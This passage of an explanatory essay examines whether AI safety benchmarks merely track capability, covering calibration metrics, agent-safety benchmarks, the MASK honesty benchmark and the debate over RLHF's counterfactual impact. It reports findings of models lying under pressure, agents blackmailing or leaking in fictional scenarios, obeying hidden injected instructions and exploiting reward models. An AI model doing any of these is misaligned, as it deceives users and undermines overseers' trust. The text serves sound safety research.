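| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Picking the truth over a common misconception | 81.2% |
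| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Gradient-based jailbreaks | Resisting attack text found by automated search | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion back | −66.8% |
| Biosecurity part of WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

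The four high correlations are easy to explain in hindsight. People prefer competent answers, and a model that knows more science also knows more about popular misconceptions. GPQA is on the list because researchers use it in experiments on supervising models that know more than their supervisors, but it consists of difficult science questions.

ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern ethics, but their correlations with general capability have opposite signs. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise what is right, while MACHIAVELLI tests how it acts in a game. Ren, Basart and colleagues suggest that tests of knowledge may follow capability while tests of propensity, meaning how a model tends to behave, may not. But they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation, because plausible arguments about which safety topics are separate from capability had often been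 wrong.

A safety benchmark's correlation with general capability can depend on how it is scored and which questions are included. When models write their own answers to TruthfulQA's questions, the correlation is 32.8% if only truth counts and 72.9% if answers must also be informative. "I have no comment" is acceptable under the first rule, and a weak model can say it as easily as a strong one. BBQ, a test of social bias, has ambiguous questions, which the text doesn't give enough information to answer, and disambiguated questions, which it does. The correlation is −37.3% for the ambiguous questions and 76.8% for the disambiguated ones, presumably because the disambiguated ones mostly test reading. BBQ includes the disambiguated questions only for comparison, but Ren, Basart and colleagues report that Google DeepMind has presented them as a measure of safety.

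A strongly negative correlation with capability also needs careful interpretation. The biosecurity score has the strongest correlation in the table, and it falls as capability rises. A developer can't raise it by training a bigger model, which makes it hard to use for safetywashing in the usual way. However, training a less capable model could raise it. A higher score on a benchmark like this is therefore weak evidence of better safety unless the model's general capabilities have held up.

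### Calibration measured in two ways

Calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, is the clearest example of how a safety score can contain a capability score. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, where lower is better. If *c* is the model's confidence in its chosen answer and *p*(*c*) is how often answers given with that confidence are correct, then

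*Brier score* = E[(*p*(*c*) − *c*)²] + E[*p*(*c*)(1 − *p*(*c*))].

E means the average over all answers. The first term is the calibration error, which is zero when confidence matches accuracy. The second is the refinement term, which contains no comparison between confidence and accuracy. It shrinks as the model's answers become reliably right.

Suppose model A is right 60 percent of the time and always states 60 percent confidence, while model B is right 90 percent of the time and always states 100 percent confidence:

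| | Calibration error term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | (0.6 − 0.6)² = 0 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Model B | (0.9 − 1.0)² = 0.01 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.10 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated and model B is overconfident, yet B has the better Brier score because it is more capable. The root mean squared (RMS) calibration error, which is the square root of the first term alone, is 0 for A and 0.1 for B, so it correctly ranks A as better calibrated.

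Ren, Basart and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the correlation with accuracy was 95.5% for the Brier score and only 20.1% for RMS calibration error. For image models on ImageNet, the figures were 98.5% and 15.2%. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the RMS correlation was 47.9%, above their own threshold for "low", but it fell to −7.0% once they had adjusted each model's overall level of confidence. Their statement that the choice of dataset made no significant difference is therefore slightly overstated. The Brier score correlated with accuracy more strongly than RMS error did on every dataset, but the size of the RMS correlation varied.

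### What the correlation cannot settle

Correlations across models depend on which models companies happened to release and how they trained them. One reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer, and newer models have probably had more safety work. A safety score could then rise with capability even if capability contributed nothing to it. The reader added that if developers start removing weapons knowledge from their best models, the correlation for weapons benchmarks will turn positive without any change to the benchmarks. Someone could also produce the correlation they want by choosing which models to include.

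One of the researchers agreed that the correlations don't show causation and that they depend on the choice of models and capability tests, but defended them as a practical starting point for predicting which safety problems will persist as models grow. The researcher thought the method worked best within one class of models, or even one family. This defence is fair for a funder choosing between research areas, but much less help to someone judging a single technique, because a technique changes a particular model.

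A safety score's correlation with capability across models doesn't show whether a particular method raised the score by making a model more capable. Suppose a truthfulness score has a 90% correlation with capability, and a new training method adds ten points to one model's score without making that model any more capable. The whole gain is a safety effect, despite the correlation. A method may also raise capability along with a safety score that previously had no correlation with it. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to test the same model's safety and capability with and without the method.

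Ren, Basart and colleagues say the Brier score may isolate calibration well when researchers compare methods on one model. But they worry that researchers stop holding the model fixed once a benchmark becomes popular. They say this happened in research on how image models cope with corrupted pictures, where early metrics controlled for capability and later studies moved away from them. They therefore prefer benchmarks designed to separate safety from capability.

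A safety property can matter even if it improves with capability. If a better model gives fewer false medical answers, it misleads fewer patients, whatever caused the improvement. A high correlation with capability suggests that future models will have more of the property by default, so extra research on it earns less credit. But the correlation doesn't show that they will have enough of it. Three models that score 41, 42 and 43 percent in order of capability have a perfect rank correlation and still fail most of the time.

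A related criticism concerned the word "slope", which appears in one of the study's diagrams but not in its description of the method. A reader suggested that safetywashing depends on how much scores vary across models, because nobody can advertise a big safety gain on a benchmark where every model scores about the same. One of the researchers conceded that the team hadn't thought closely about slope versus correlation and agreed that the spread of scores was the more natural way to put it.

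The post also says that researchers would ideally find training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability, so that safety improves automatically as models become more capable. If they succeed, safety research will have caused those properties to correlate highly with capability. A high correlation can therefore be a reason to doubt a new safety claim even when it results from earlier safety work.

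These correlations are uncertain because they come from only 26 models. A standard approximation that treats the models as independent gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 62% to 91% for TruthfulQA's 81.2% correlation, which is high throughout. For the −28.4% correlation on gradient-based jailbreaks, the interval is roughly −61% to +12%, which is compatible with a strong negative relationship or none. The real uncertainty is greater because the models aren't independent, with eight of the 26 belonging to the Qwen1.5 family. Among base models, which haven't had conversational fine-tuning, the jailbreak correlation was −61.5%.

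### Removing capability from a correlation

Researchers often defend a safety benchmark by showing that it predicts some other safety outcome. But if capable models do well on both, the two will correlate even when they have nothing else in common. A partial correlation estimates how much of the relationship remains after removing capability. For a safety score *s*, an outcome *o* and capability *c*,

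*r*(*s*,*o* given *c*) = (*r*ₛₒ − *r*ₛ𝒸 × *r*ₒ𝒸) / √((1 − *r*ₛ𝒸²)(1 − *r*ₒ𝒸²)).

Suppose the safety score and the outcome correlate at 0.6, and capability correlates with the safety score at 0.8 and with the outcome at 0.7. Capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 between the safety score and the outcome. The partial correlation, which controls for capability, is (0.6 − 0.56) / √(0.36 × 0.51), or about 0.09, so the 0.6 correlation supports the benchmark much less than it appears to. If the safety score had correlated with capability at only 0.3, the partial correlation would have been about 0.57.

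This adjustment depends on measuring capability well. Suppose the capability test is noisy and correlates at only 0.8 with actual capability. The 0.8 and 0.7 in the example then shrink to 0.64 and 0.56, and the partial correlation rises from 0.09 to 0.38. The benchmark would seem to provide a fair amount of independent safety information when it provides hardly any. A partial correlation based on a narrow capability test can therefore overstate how much a safety benchmark measures beyond capability.

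### Seven models and eighteen models

In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (July 2026), Wang, Han and colleagues applied these ideas to benchmarks for AI agents. They asked whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could substitute one safety score for another. They ran up to 22 models, all released in 2024 or 2025, on four benchmarks. In R-Judge, a model reads records of agents at work and labels each record safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks.

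They first found a problem that has nothing to do with capability. R-Judge's headline metric is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × *precision* × *recall* / (*precision* + *recall*).

Of the 571 records, 301 (52.7 percent) are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 is 0.690. That is higher than the F1 of five of the 21 models with usable results, although all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97 percent of the safe records as safe but had an F1 of only 0.702. Balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on safe and unsafe records, is 0.5 for the program that always answers "unsafe", the same as for random guessing.

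R-Judge's correlation with capability also depended on the metric. Its correlation with MMLU was 0.76 for F1 and 0.71 for balanced accuracy, but 0.16 for specificity, the share of safe records that a model labels as safe. By the standard of Ren, Basart and colleagues, specificity looks like the best safety metric of the three. But a program that labels everything safe has perfect specificity, so a low correlation with capability doesn't make a metric valid.

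AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a model that tries and fails counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score on the main panel, at 0.89, but the score alone doesn't separate refusals from failed attempts. The same model labelled only 4 percent of R-Judge's safe records as safe.

Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (+0.02) between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety across 18 models. With an earlier set of seven models, the correlation was −0.64, and they thought they had found a trade-off in which models that were better at recognising harmless activity seemed more willing to do harm. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, about a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The 18-model result is also fragile, since leaving out one developer's models can shift the correlation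 to between −0.22 and +0.39.

Wang and colleagues then compared the benchmark scores with three separately measured outcomes: completing customer-service tasks, avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and resisting jailbreaks. To get the adjusted figures, they ranked the models on each measure, removed the part of each ranking that a combined MMLU and GPQA score could predict, and correlated what was left.

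| | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU and GPQA, unadjusted | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge specificity, adjusted | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| R-Judge balanced accuracy, adjusted | +0.19 | +0.04 | −0.20 |
| InjecAgent, adjusted | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm, adjusted | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

Only the adjusted correlation between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance stands out. Its 95 percent interval, from resampling developers, runs from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so the correlation shows that they agree, not that AgentHarm measures safety in general. The correlation also leaves out two models without a usable AgentHarm result. If both had scored as very safe, the interval would include zero.

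The small figures elsewhere in the table are only weak evidence that there is no relationship. With 18 models, a study like this has an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation only if it is at least about 0.62. The adjustment may also have missed much of what makes an agent capable, because MMLU and GPQA measure knowledge, not tool use or planning.

On the first panel, more knowledgeable models tended to blackmail and leak more often. This pattern weakened when Wang and colleagues added newer models, for a total of 41 from 12 developers. The correlation between knowledge and avoiding blackmail and leaks went from −0.44 to −0.16, and the correlation between knowledge and resisting jailbreaks went from +0.08 to +0.34. The intervals for both changes include zero, so they may be due to chance. Adding the five newer models with usable R-Judge results lowered the adjusted correlation between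 R-Judge specificity and avoiding blackmail and leaks from the +0.37 in the table to +0.23, across 25 models. None of the newer models has results on the other three agent benchmarks or the customer-service test, so the adjusted figures for InjecAgent, AgentHarm and task success are unchanged.

The larger panel also allowed a rough test of the suggestion to calculate correlations within one family of models. For avoiding blackmail and leaks, the correlation with knowledge was +0.71 among five Anthropic models and −1.00 among four from Mistral, but groups this small can't settle much. A matched-capability comparison was more informative. Of three models with similar knowledge scores, o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks 99 percent of the time, Grok-4.3 70 percent and DeepSeek-V3 19 percent. Something other than general knowledge makes a large difference to this behaviour, though the comparison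 doesn't identify what.

Agent-safety benchmarks have also disagreed outside this audit. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on four such benchmarks and measured the agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no agreement. W was 0.10, which is no better than chance. Benchmarks that test different behaviours needn't agree, but a developer who reports only one chooses which ranking the public sees.

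A safety test whose scores correlate weakly with capability may still fail to predict real behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that this is a problem for tests that present a short scenario and ask a model what it would do, including MACHIAVELLI, one of the benchmarks that did well in the 2024 study. A real agent receives a long stream of emails, files and messages, has to work out for itself that something is at stake, and can take many more actions than a test offers. They acknowledge that their evidence is preliminary and that the question is empirical. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 percent rely mainly on simple pass or fail rates, which ignore how serious each failure would be.

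### A benchmark that separates honesty from knowledge

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), some of whom worked on the 2024 study, built a benchmark of the kind it had recommended. *The MASK Benchmark* aims to measure honesty separately from accuracy by comparing what a model believes, what it says under pressure, and what is true. A model is accurate if its belief matches the truth, and it lies if its statement contradicts its belief.

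One of their propositions concerns the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4 percent. If a model gives that figure when someone asks neutrally, but says 4 percent when instructed to defend a politician's record, it is accurate but dishonest. A model that believes the rate was 15 percent and says so in both situations is honest, though inaccurate. A test that checks only whether statements are true can't distinguish a model that is mistaken from one that is lying.

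To measure a model's "belief", the researchers ask it the neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no propositions, add two related questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief. A second model converts each answer into a value for the proposition, and a program compares the values. Human labels for 150 examples matched the automated result 86.4 percent of the time. The honesty score is 1 minus the share of examples in which the model lies, so evasive answers don't lower it.

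The design separated accuracy from honesty. Across 27 models, training compute correlated positively with accuracy (87.3%) and negatively with honesty (−59.9%). Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right on 82.2% of the propositions and lied on 26.6%, while Grok 2 was right on 72.5% and lied on 63.0%.

But part of the negative correlation comes from the scoring. A model with no stable belief can't contradict it, so knowing less can improve a model's honesty score. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, lied in 13.1 percent of cases, which gives it a better score than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But it was openly honest in 13.9 percent, compared with 47.6 percent for Claude. The order reverses among cases where a model was either honest or lying, with Claude honest in 64 percent of them and Llama in 51 percent.

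Ren, Agarwal and colleagues tested for this by leaving out examples where a model had no belief. The correlation between honesty and compute became weaker but stayed negative. It disappeared under a stricter measure that counts a single lie in ten attempts as lying. The results therefore support the claim that these models did not become more honest with scale, but it is much less clear whether they became less honest.

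Because MASK separates honesty from knowledge, researchers can also use it to test a technique on a single model. When Ren, Agarwal and colleagues instructed Llama-2-7B to be honest and truthful, its honesty score rose by 12.2 percentage points. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a larger effect from steering, which means changing a model's internal activity as it runs. Three versions of steering raised the score of Llama-3.3-70B from 53.6 percent to between 75.5 and 81.2 percent. The gains were largest on known facts and on facts supplied in the prompt, and smaller on made-up statistics. These comparisons are better evidence about a technique than a correlation across models, because the underlying model stays the same.

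MASK is less reliable for judging individual answers. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares its labels with those of a model that read the whole conversation, and finds low agreement. That model often found lies in answers MASK had labelled honest, and when the researchers checked examples themselves, they frequently agreed with it. MASK checks only one proposition per example, so a model can mislead someone about everything else and still pass. The researchers think this matters less when comparing how honest different models tend to be, which was MASK's original purpose.

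The correlation with compute may also be out of date. Scale AI, which helped create the benchmark, keeps a leaderboard, Scale Labs' *MASK*, based on 500 private examples. By October 2026 its highest scores were about 96 percent. With extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 82.1 percent and the later Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.3 percent. Capabilities also grew over this period, so the same calculation on current models could well give a positive correlation. That still wouldn't show that capability makes models honest, because developers may have trained the newer models specifically not to lie under pressure. The leaderboard can't separate these explanations because it doesn't compare the same model with and without such training.

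## Would it have been built anyway? The case of RLHF

A technique can improve safety by more than its added capability explains, yet its developers may deserve little credit if another team was about to build the same thing. Judging this requires a counterfactual baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the work. Timing usually matters most, because someone else would eventually have discovered most useful ideas in AI. Suppose a technique prevents 100 harmful incidents a month, and a rival would have introduced it six months later. Its developers can take credit for preventing about 600 incidents, no matter how long the technique stays in use. If the technique also brings dangerous systems closer, its developers are likewise responsible only for the harm caused by those systems arriving earlier.

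Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is an unusually well-documented case. People worried about AI safety did much of the early work, and OpenAI then used the technique in ChatGPT. In 2023, one of RLHF's inventors and one of its critics publicly debated what would have happened without that early work, and gave numerical estimates.

### Training on comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues set out to train systems on goals that people can recognise but can't easily define. Nobody knows how to write a formula that rewards a robot for scrambling an egg properly, and a robot trained on a rough formula may score well without doing what anyone wanted. A person could score the robot's behaviour instead, but reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of practice, far more than anyone could watch.

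Their solution was to train a reward model on a small number of human judgements and let it do the rest of the scoring. Three processes run at the same time:

1. An agent plays an Atari game or controls a simulated robot, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair.
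3. The reward model trains on these choices, so that it gives higher rewards to the kind of behaviour people pick.

The reward model needs a rule that turns rewards into choices. If it assigns total rewards of *R*₁ and *R*₂ to two clips, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

*P* = e^*R*₁ / (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂).

Chess ratings work the same way, predicting who will win from the difference between two players' ratings. Equal rewards give each option a 50 percent chance of being chosen, and a difference of 2 gives the option with the higher reward an 88 percent chance. Training adjusts the rewards to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people choose at random 10 percent of the time, since they sometimes slip even when the answer is obvious. This assumption lowers the 88 percent to 84 percent and caps every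 prediction at 95 percent.

The agents learned most of the tasks without seeing the real score. They needed feedback on less than 1 percent of their behaviour, which took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time per task. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, for which nobody had a formula. Continuing to collect comparisons during training also helped, because an agent that trains against a fixed reward model can learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

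Several groups had thought of learning a reward from human judgement before Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, a 2026 lecture from RLHF Book, traces the idea to TAMER, a 2008 system that learned a reward from people's scores of an agent's actions. Christiano and colleagues describe their algorithm as the same basic approach that Akrour and co-authors took in 2012 and 2014. They claim that their contribution was making it work with deep neural networks on much harder tasks. A baseline without the 2017 paper should therefore include the earlier work.

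### From summaries to ChatGPT

Christiano wanted to use RLHF on language models from early on. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he recalls a prototype from mid-2017 that did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, then built a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team and refined the method until it seemed ready for products.

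Summarisation was an early test of RLHF. The survey *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (2023) describes how labellers chose the better of two summaries, which is much less work than writing a good one. In another project, WebGPT, labellers chose between answers that the model had researched on the web.

OpenAI then applied RLHF to the requests of its paying customers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT in three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, GPT-3 learned to imitate good answers that people had written, using about 13,000 prompts. Labellers then ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned from the rankings. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, so this is an efficient way to collect comparisons.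 Finally, the model answered 31,000 more prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to raise

*score* = *r* − β log(*p*ₙₑᵥᵥ / *p*ₛᵤₚ),

where *r* is the reward model's rating of an answer, *p*ₙₑᵥᵥ is the probability that the new model writes that answer, and *p*ₛᵤₚ is the probability that the supervised model would have written it. If the new model is ten times as likely to write the answer, it pays a penalty of 2.3β. The penalty keeps the model from drifting towards strange answers that only the reward model likes.

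The best-known result is that labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The results for the largest InstructGPT model, or for all sizes together, were more mixed on safety than on helpfulness:

| What Ouyang and colleagues measured | Result for InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| Preference over GPT-3 | Preferred 85% of the time |
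| Preference over GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt | Preferred 71% of the time |
| Preference over the supervised model alone | Preferred 73% of the time |
| Made-up information in tasks such as summarising a given text | 21% of answers, against 41% for GPT-3 |
| Toxic text when asked to be respectful | About 25% less than GPT-3 |
| Toxic text with no such request | About the same as GPT-3 |
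| Toxic text when asked for it | Much more than GPT-3 |
| Social bias | No improvement |

The increase in toxic text on request comes from how OpenAI trained the model. When a user asked for something harmful, labellers prioritised helpfulness during training, but in the final evaluation they prioritised truthfulness and harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps the model's greatest limitation is that it tends to follow harmful instructions.

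RLHF also imposed an alignment tax, lowering the model's scores on two reading-comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), a common-sense test (HellaSwag) and translation from French. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the process reduced the losses on every test and raised the model's HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, but the model still trailed GPT-3 on the other three. Training the model took about 60 units of computation, less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used for GPT-3 itself.

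These results show what alternatives developers had in 2022, which we need to know to set a baseline for ChatGPT. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so its behavior is no reason to choose a training method today.

ChatGPT came out in November 2022. John Schulman, who led its creation, described the work in a 2024 interview with Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder) — Reasoning, RLHF, & plan for 2027 AGI*. His team trained GPT-3.5, a stronger model than GPT-3, for conversation and later mixed in the data from the instruction-following models. Schulman thought a chat assistant was easier to train because labellers had an intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should behave, while "complete this text, but in a nice or helpful way" had confused both them and the model.

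### Christiano's defence

Two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano, who by then ran the Alignment Research Center, published his defence of the work. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was for people, perhaps with AI assistants, to judge a model's actions and train it to favour those they rated highly. He expected the basic version to run into trouble with more powerful systems, because people might be unable to judge an action's consequences, and a model might behave well until it was strong enough to do serious harm before anyone could react.

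Christiano wanted other researchers to work on those problems. Before 2017, though, most of the people he talked to saw no point in studying what would go wrong later, because they thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more mundane reasons. A working version of RLHF addressed that objection. It also provided tools needed for more ambitious proposals such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge.

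In his post, Christiano took seriously the charge that RLHF makes AI more profitable and so speeds up dangerous progress. He thought the effect was small because imitating good examples worked nearly as well, developers had other ways of fixing obvious problems, and somebody was more certain to do RLHF as it became more valuable. In a later footnote, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI, though not the top 10. He estimated that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. These estimates are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days.

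He did not argue that all such work is good. In the post, he warned against treating progress in RLHF as progress in alignment and asked that each project explain which important failure it addresses.

### Habryka's ten billion dollars

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment. He said it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. He credited most of this to RLHF, which he considered roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and doubted that it would have happened anyway. He argued that in the year and a half since GPT-3, no other lab focused on capabilities had set up RLHF except Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. The gap was actually almost two and a half years, which helps his argument. But Christiano pointed out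 that GPT-3.5 was also a better model than GPT-3, which weakens the claim that RLHF was the only real difference.

Christiano first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable. He argued that anyone who attributes such sums to ChatGPT must also attribute large sums to OpenAI's existence, the decisions of Google's managers, better chips and many other factors, and that the total soon exceeds all the variation there is to explain. Habryka then explained the calculation. Total AI investment in 2023 might be $200 billion to $500 billion. It could easily vary by half from year to year, and about half of that variation might depend on which products succeed. That leaves $50 billion to $125 billion, and $10 billion is 8 to 20 percent of that amount.

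Christiano had meant a much narrower kind of investment, and he was probably happy to agree under this broad definition. He also corrected his own objection in Habryka's favour. The squares of independent effects add up, so a hundred separate causes that each raise or lower the total by $10 billion produce a typical variation of only √(100 × 10²) = $100 billion. A single cause can therefore have a larger effect than its share of a simple sum would suggest.

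They were still some way apart on what the money meant for the arrival of powerful AI. The figures from the thread are easy to confuse, because they answer different questions:

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | 2 to 5 percent more AI investment | One to two weeks, or under one week if the increase lasts a single year |
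| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | One to four weeks |
| Habryka | The effects of ChatGPT | Eight to sixteen weeks |

Habryka's estimate is higher partly because investment that follows ChatGPT is more likely to go directly into general AI, which Habryka guessed made each dollar three to five times as harmful. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT made a huge difference to the race. None of the four figures covers RLHF as a whole, but Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF responsible for at least four to eight weeks.

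### Could supervised fine-tuning have replaced it?

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what OpenAI would have released without RLHF. Christiano thought a ChatGPT trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. In his view, ChatGPT succeeded because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could use, at a time when the public hadn't noticed how far language models had come. Habryka thought RLHF gave developers much finer control, especially over the offensive or controversial answers that had ruined earlier chatbots.

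The InstructGPT experiment partly supports each of them. Labellers preferred the RLHF model to the supervised one 73 percent of the time, a nontrivial difference. But they also preferred the supervised model to GPT-3 with a good prompt, so imitation had already achieved part of the improvement. They were also rating answers to ordinary requests, while Habryka was worried about what happens when thousands of people try to make a chatbot misbehave.

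Two of OpenAI's later models allow a more direct comparison. According to commenters in the thread, OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by fine-tuning a model on outputs that people had rated highly, and made text-davinci-003 using reinforcement learning with a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting a real but modest improvement. Another commenter had found the older model unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out. OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, so any improvement may not be due to reinforcement learning alone.

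A few weeks later Habryka pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's chatbot for its search engine Bing, which had become notorious for hostile replies. Habryka believed, based on an outsider's guess, that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and called the result economically unviable. One commenter objected that Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models trained without RLHF did not, which suggested that Microsoft had done the supervised training badly. Habryka admitted that this was plausible and offered a bet on whether more supervised training would fix it.

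Schulman's later account is the most informative because his team had built ChatGPT. When Patel asked whether outsiders could have made it by fine-tuning OpenAI's models, Schulman replied that with access to GPT-3.5 they could have come "decently close". But he said that one round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough, and that they would have needed several rounds in which people edited the model's own outputs, which "looks a bit more like RL".

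This makes the question less clear-cut than either side suggested. "Supervised fine-tuning" can mean imitating answers that people wrote, or imitating the model's own answers after people have selected or corrected them. The closest substitutes for RLHF are of the second kind, which also depends on human feedback. So a sensible baseline for late 2022 is a chatbot trained on a cruder form of human feedback, probably somewhat worse and perhaps released some months later.

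### Were other groups close?

Christiano thought someone else would probably have done RLHF, and gave Schulman's team as his example. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models because of GPT-3's success, which would have happened without RLHF. Habryka was unconvinced by the example because Schulman also cared about safety, worked at the same company as Christiano, and might have dropped the project if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI. He wanted to see RLHF teams in organisations that Christiano and his colleagues hadn't influenced.

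Other RLHF chatbots existed by early 2023. *Transforming Human Interactions with AI via Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback RLHF* (2023), a report from MIT, lists DeepMind's Sparrow and Anthropic's Claude beside ChatGPT. But neither Sparrow nor Claude passes Habryka's test. Three of the six researchers behind the 2017 paper worked at DeepMind, and Irving had moved there after starting OpenAI's language-model team. Google's chatbots Meena and LaMDA had a more separate history. Schulman remembered them as base models specialised for chat, which were good at playing a persona for fun but less useful for tasks such as improving code.

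The evidence therefore differs for the idea, the engineering and the product. Other researchers had published the idea years before 2017. The engineering for language models came mostly from one network of people, so it is hard to say how long anyone else would have taken. For the product, Google already had capable chatbots, and it had a strong reason to improve them once a competitor showed that people wanted one.

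### Does an early advance make later ones smaller?

Christiano also argued that slowing progress now leads to faster progress later. If developers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer and then reacted more abruptly when they found out. He thought the gap between what models could do and what the public believed would have closed anyway, at the latest around the release of GPT-4, which came out in March 2023.

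He put rough numbers on this in another interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, from late 2023. He guessed that if the world slowed AI development by a year, researchers would later make up half to two-thirds of the delay by catching up on the easy improvements they had missed, leaving four to six months. If the same holds in reverse, Habryka's eight to sixteen weeks of acceleration shrink to about three to eight. Christiano was talking about a slowdown of the whole field, so applying his figure to a single product is a stretch.

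This argument lowers the estimate of the harm ChatGPT did but does not bring it to zero, and Christiano didn't claim that it did. He told Patel that the acceleration from ChatGPT was probably still bad on balance, though much less bad than speeding up AI in general, because it had also led governments to start preparing. Some effects may not reverse, since a company drawn into the race by an early success doesn't leave when the rest of the field catches up. Habryka's main worry, beyond timelines, was that ChatGPT had drawn in large companies that were less careful than the existing labs and would make regulation harder.

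### "It would have happened anyway" and "our work mattered"

Habryka also complained that the arguments for working on RLHF were inconsistent. In earlier discussions, some people had defended the work because it might not happen without them, but when critics brought up the acceleration, defenders said it would have happened anyway. Any safety team with a useful product is tempted to argue this way. If a team made the work happen only two weeks early, it deserves credit for two weeks of benefit and blame for two weeks of acceleration, unless it can explain why the two periods should differ.

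Christiano said he had always expected somebody to do RLHF, and that his team did it before it mattered commercially so that research on the next problems could start sooner. On this account, we need to estimate both when researchers would otherwise have had a working method and when companies would otherwise have adopted it. His team's work may have brought the first date forward by years but the second only slightly, because companies had no use for RLHF until models were good enough.

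But according to Christiano, the most compelling argument against his work's impact is that most of the follow-up research didn't work well on GPT-3 and seemed to start working only on later models. He had expected techniques such as debate to become interesting with much smaller models, and was off by a factor of about 100 in size. Researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that suit smaller models. The early work still gave researchers practical experience and turned a speculative idea into something they could test, but the benefit was smaller than several years of lead time would suggest.

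### Dividing the credit

Even if everyone agreed on the baseline, they could still disagree about credit, because more than one group contributed. A commenter in the thread gave the example of two people who start a company that neither would have started alone. If the company is worth 10, each has a counterfactual impact of 10, and their impacts add up to 20.

With RLHF the problem is closer to the opposite, because the groups could partly replace each other. Suppose a safety team working alone would produce a benefit of 10, a product team alone would produce 8, and both together would produce 10. The product team's version might be worth less because it arrives later or leaves out some safeguards.

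A team's counterfactual credit is the actual benefit minus the benefit if that team had been absent. Here the actual benefit is 10. Without the safety team it would have been 8, so the safety team gets 2. Without the product team it would still have been 10, so the product team gets 0. The two credits add up to 2, which leaves 8 of the benefit uncredited.

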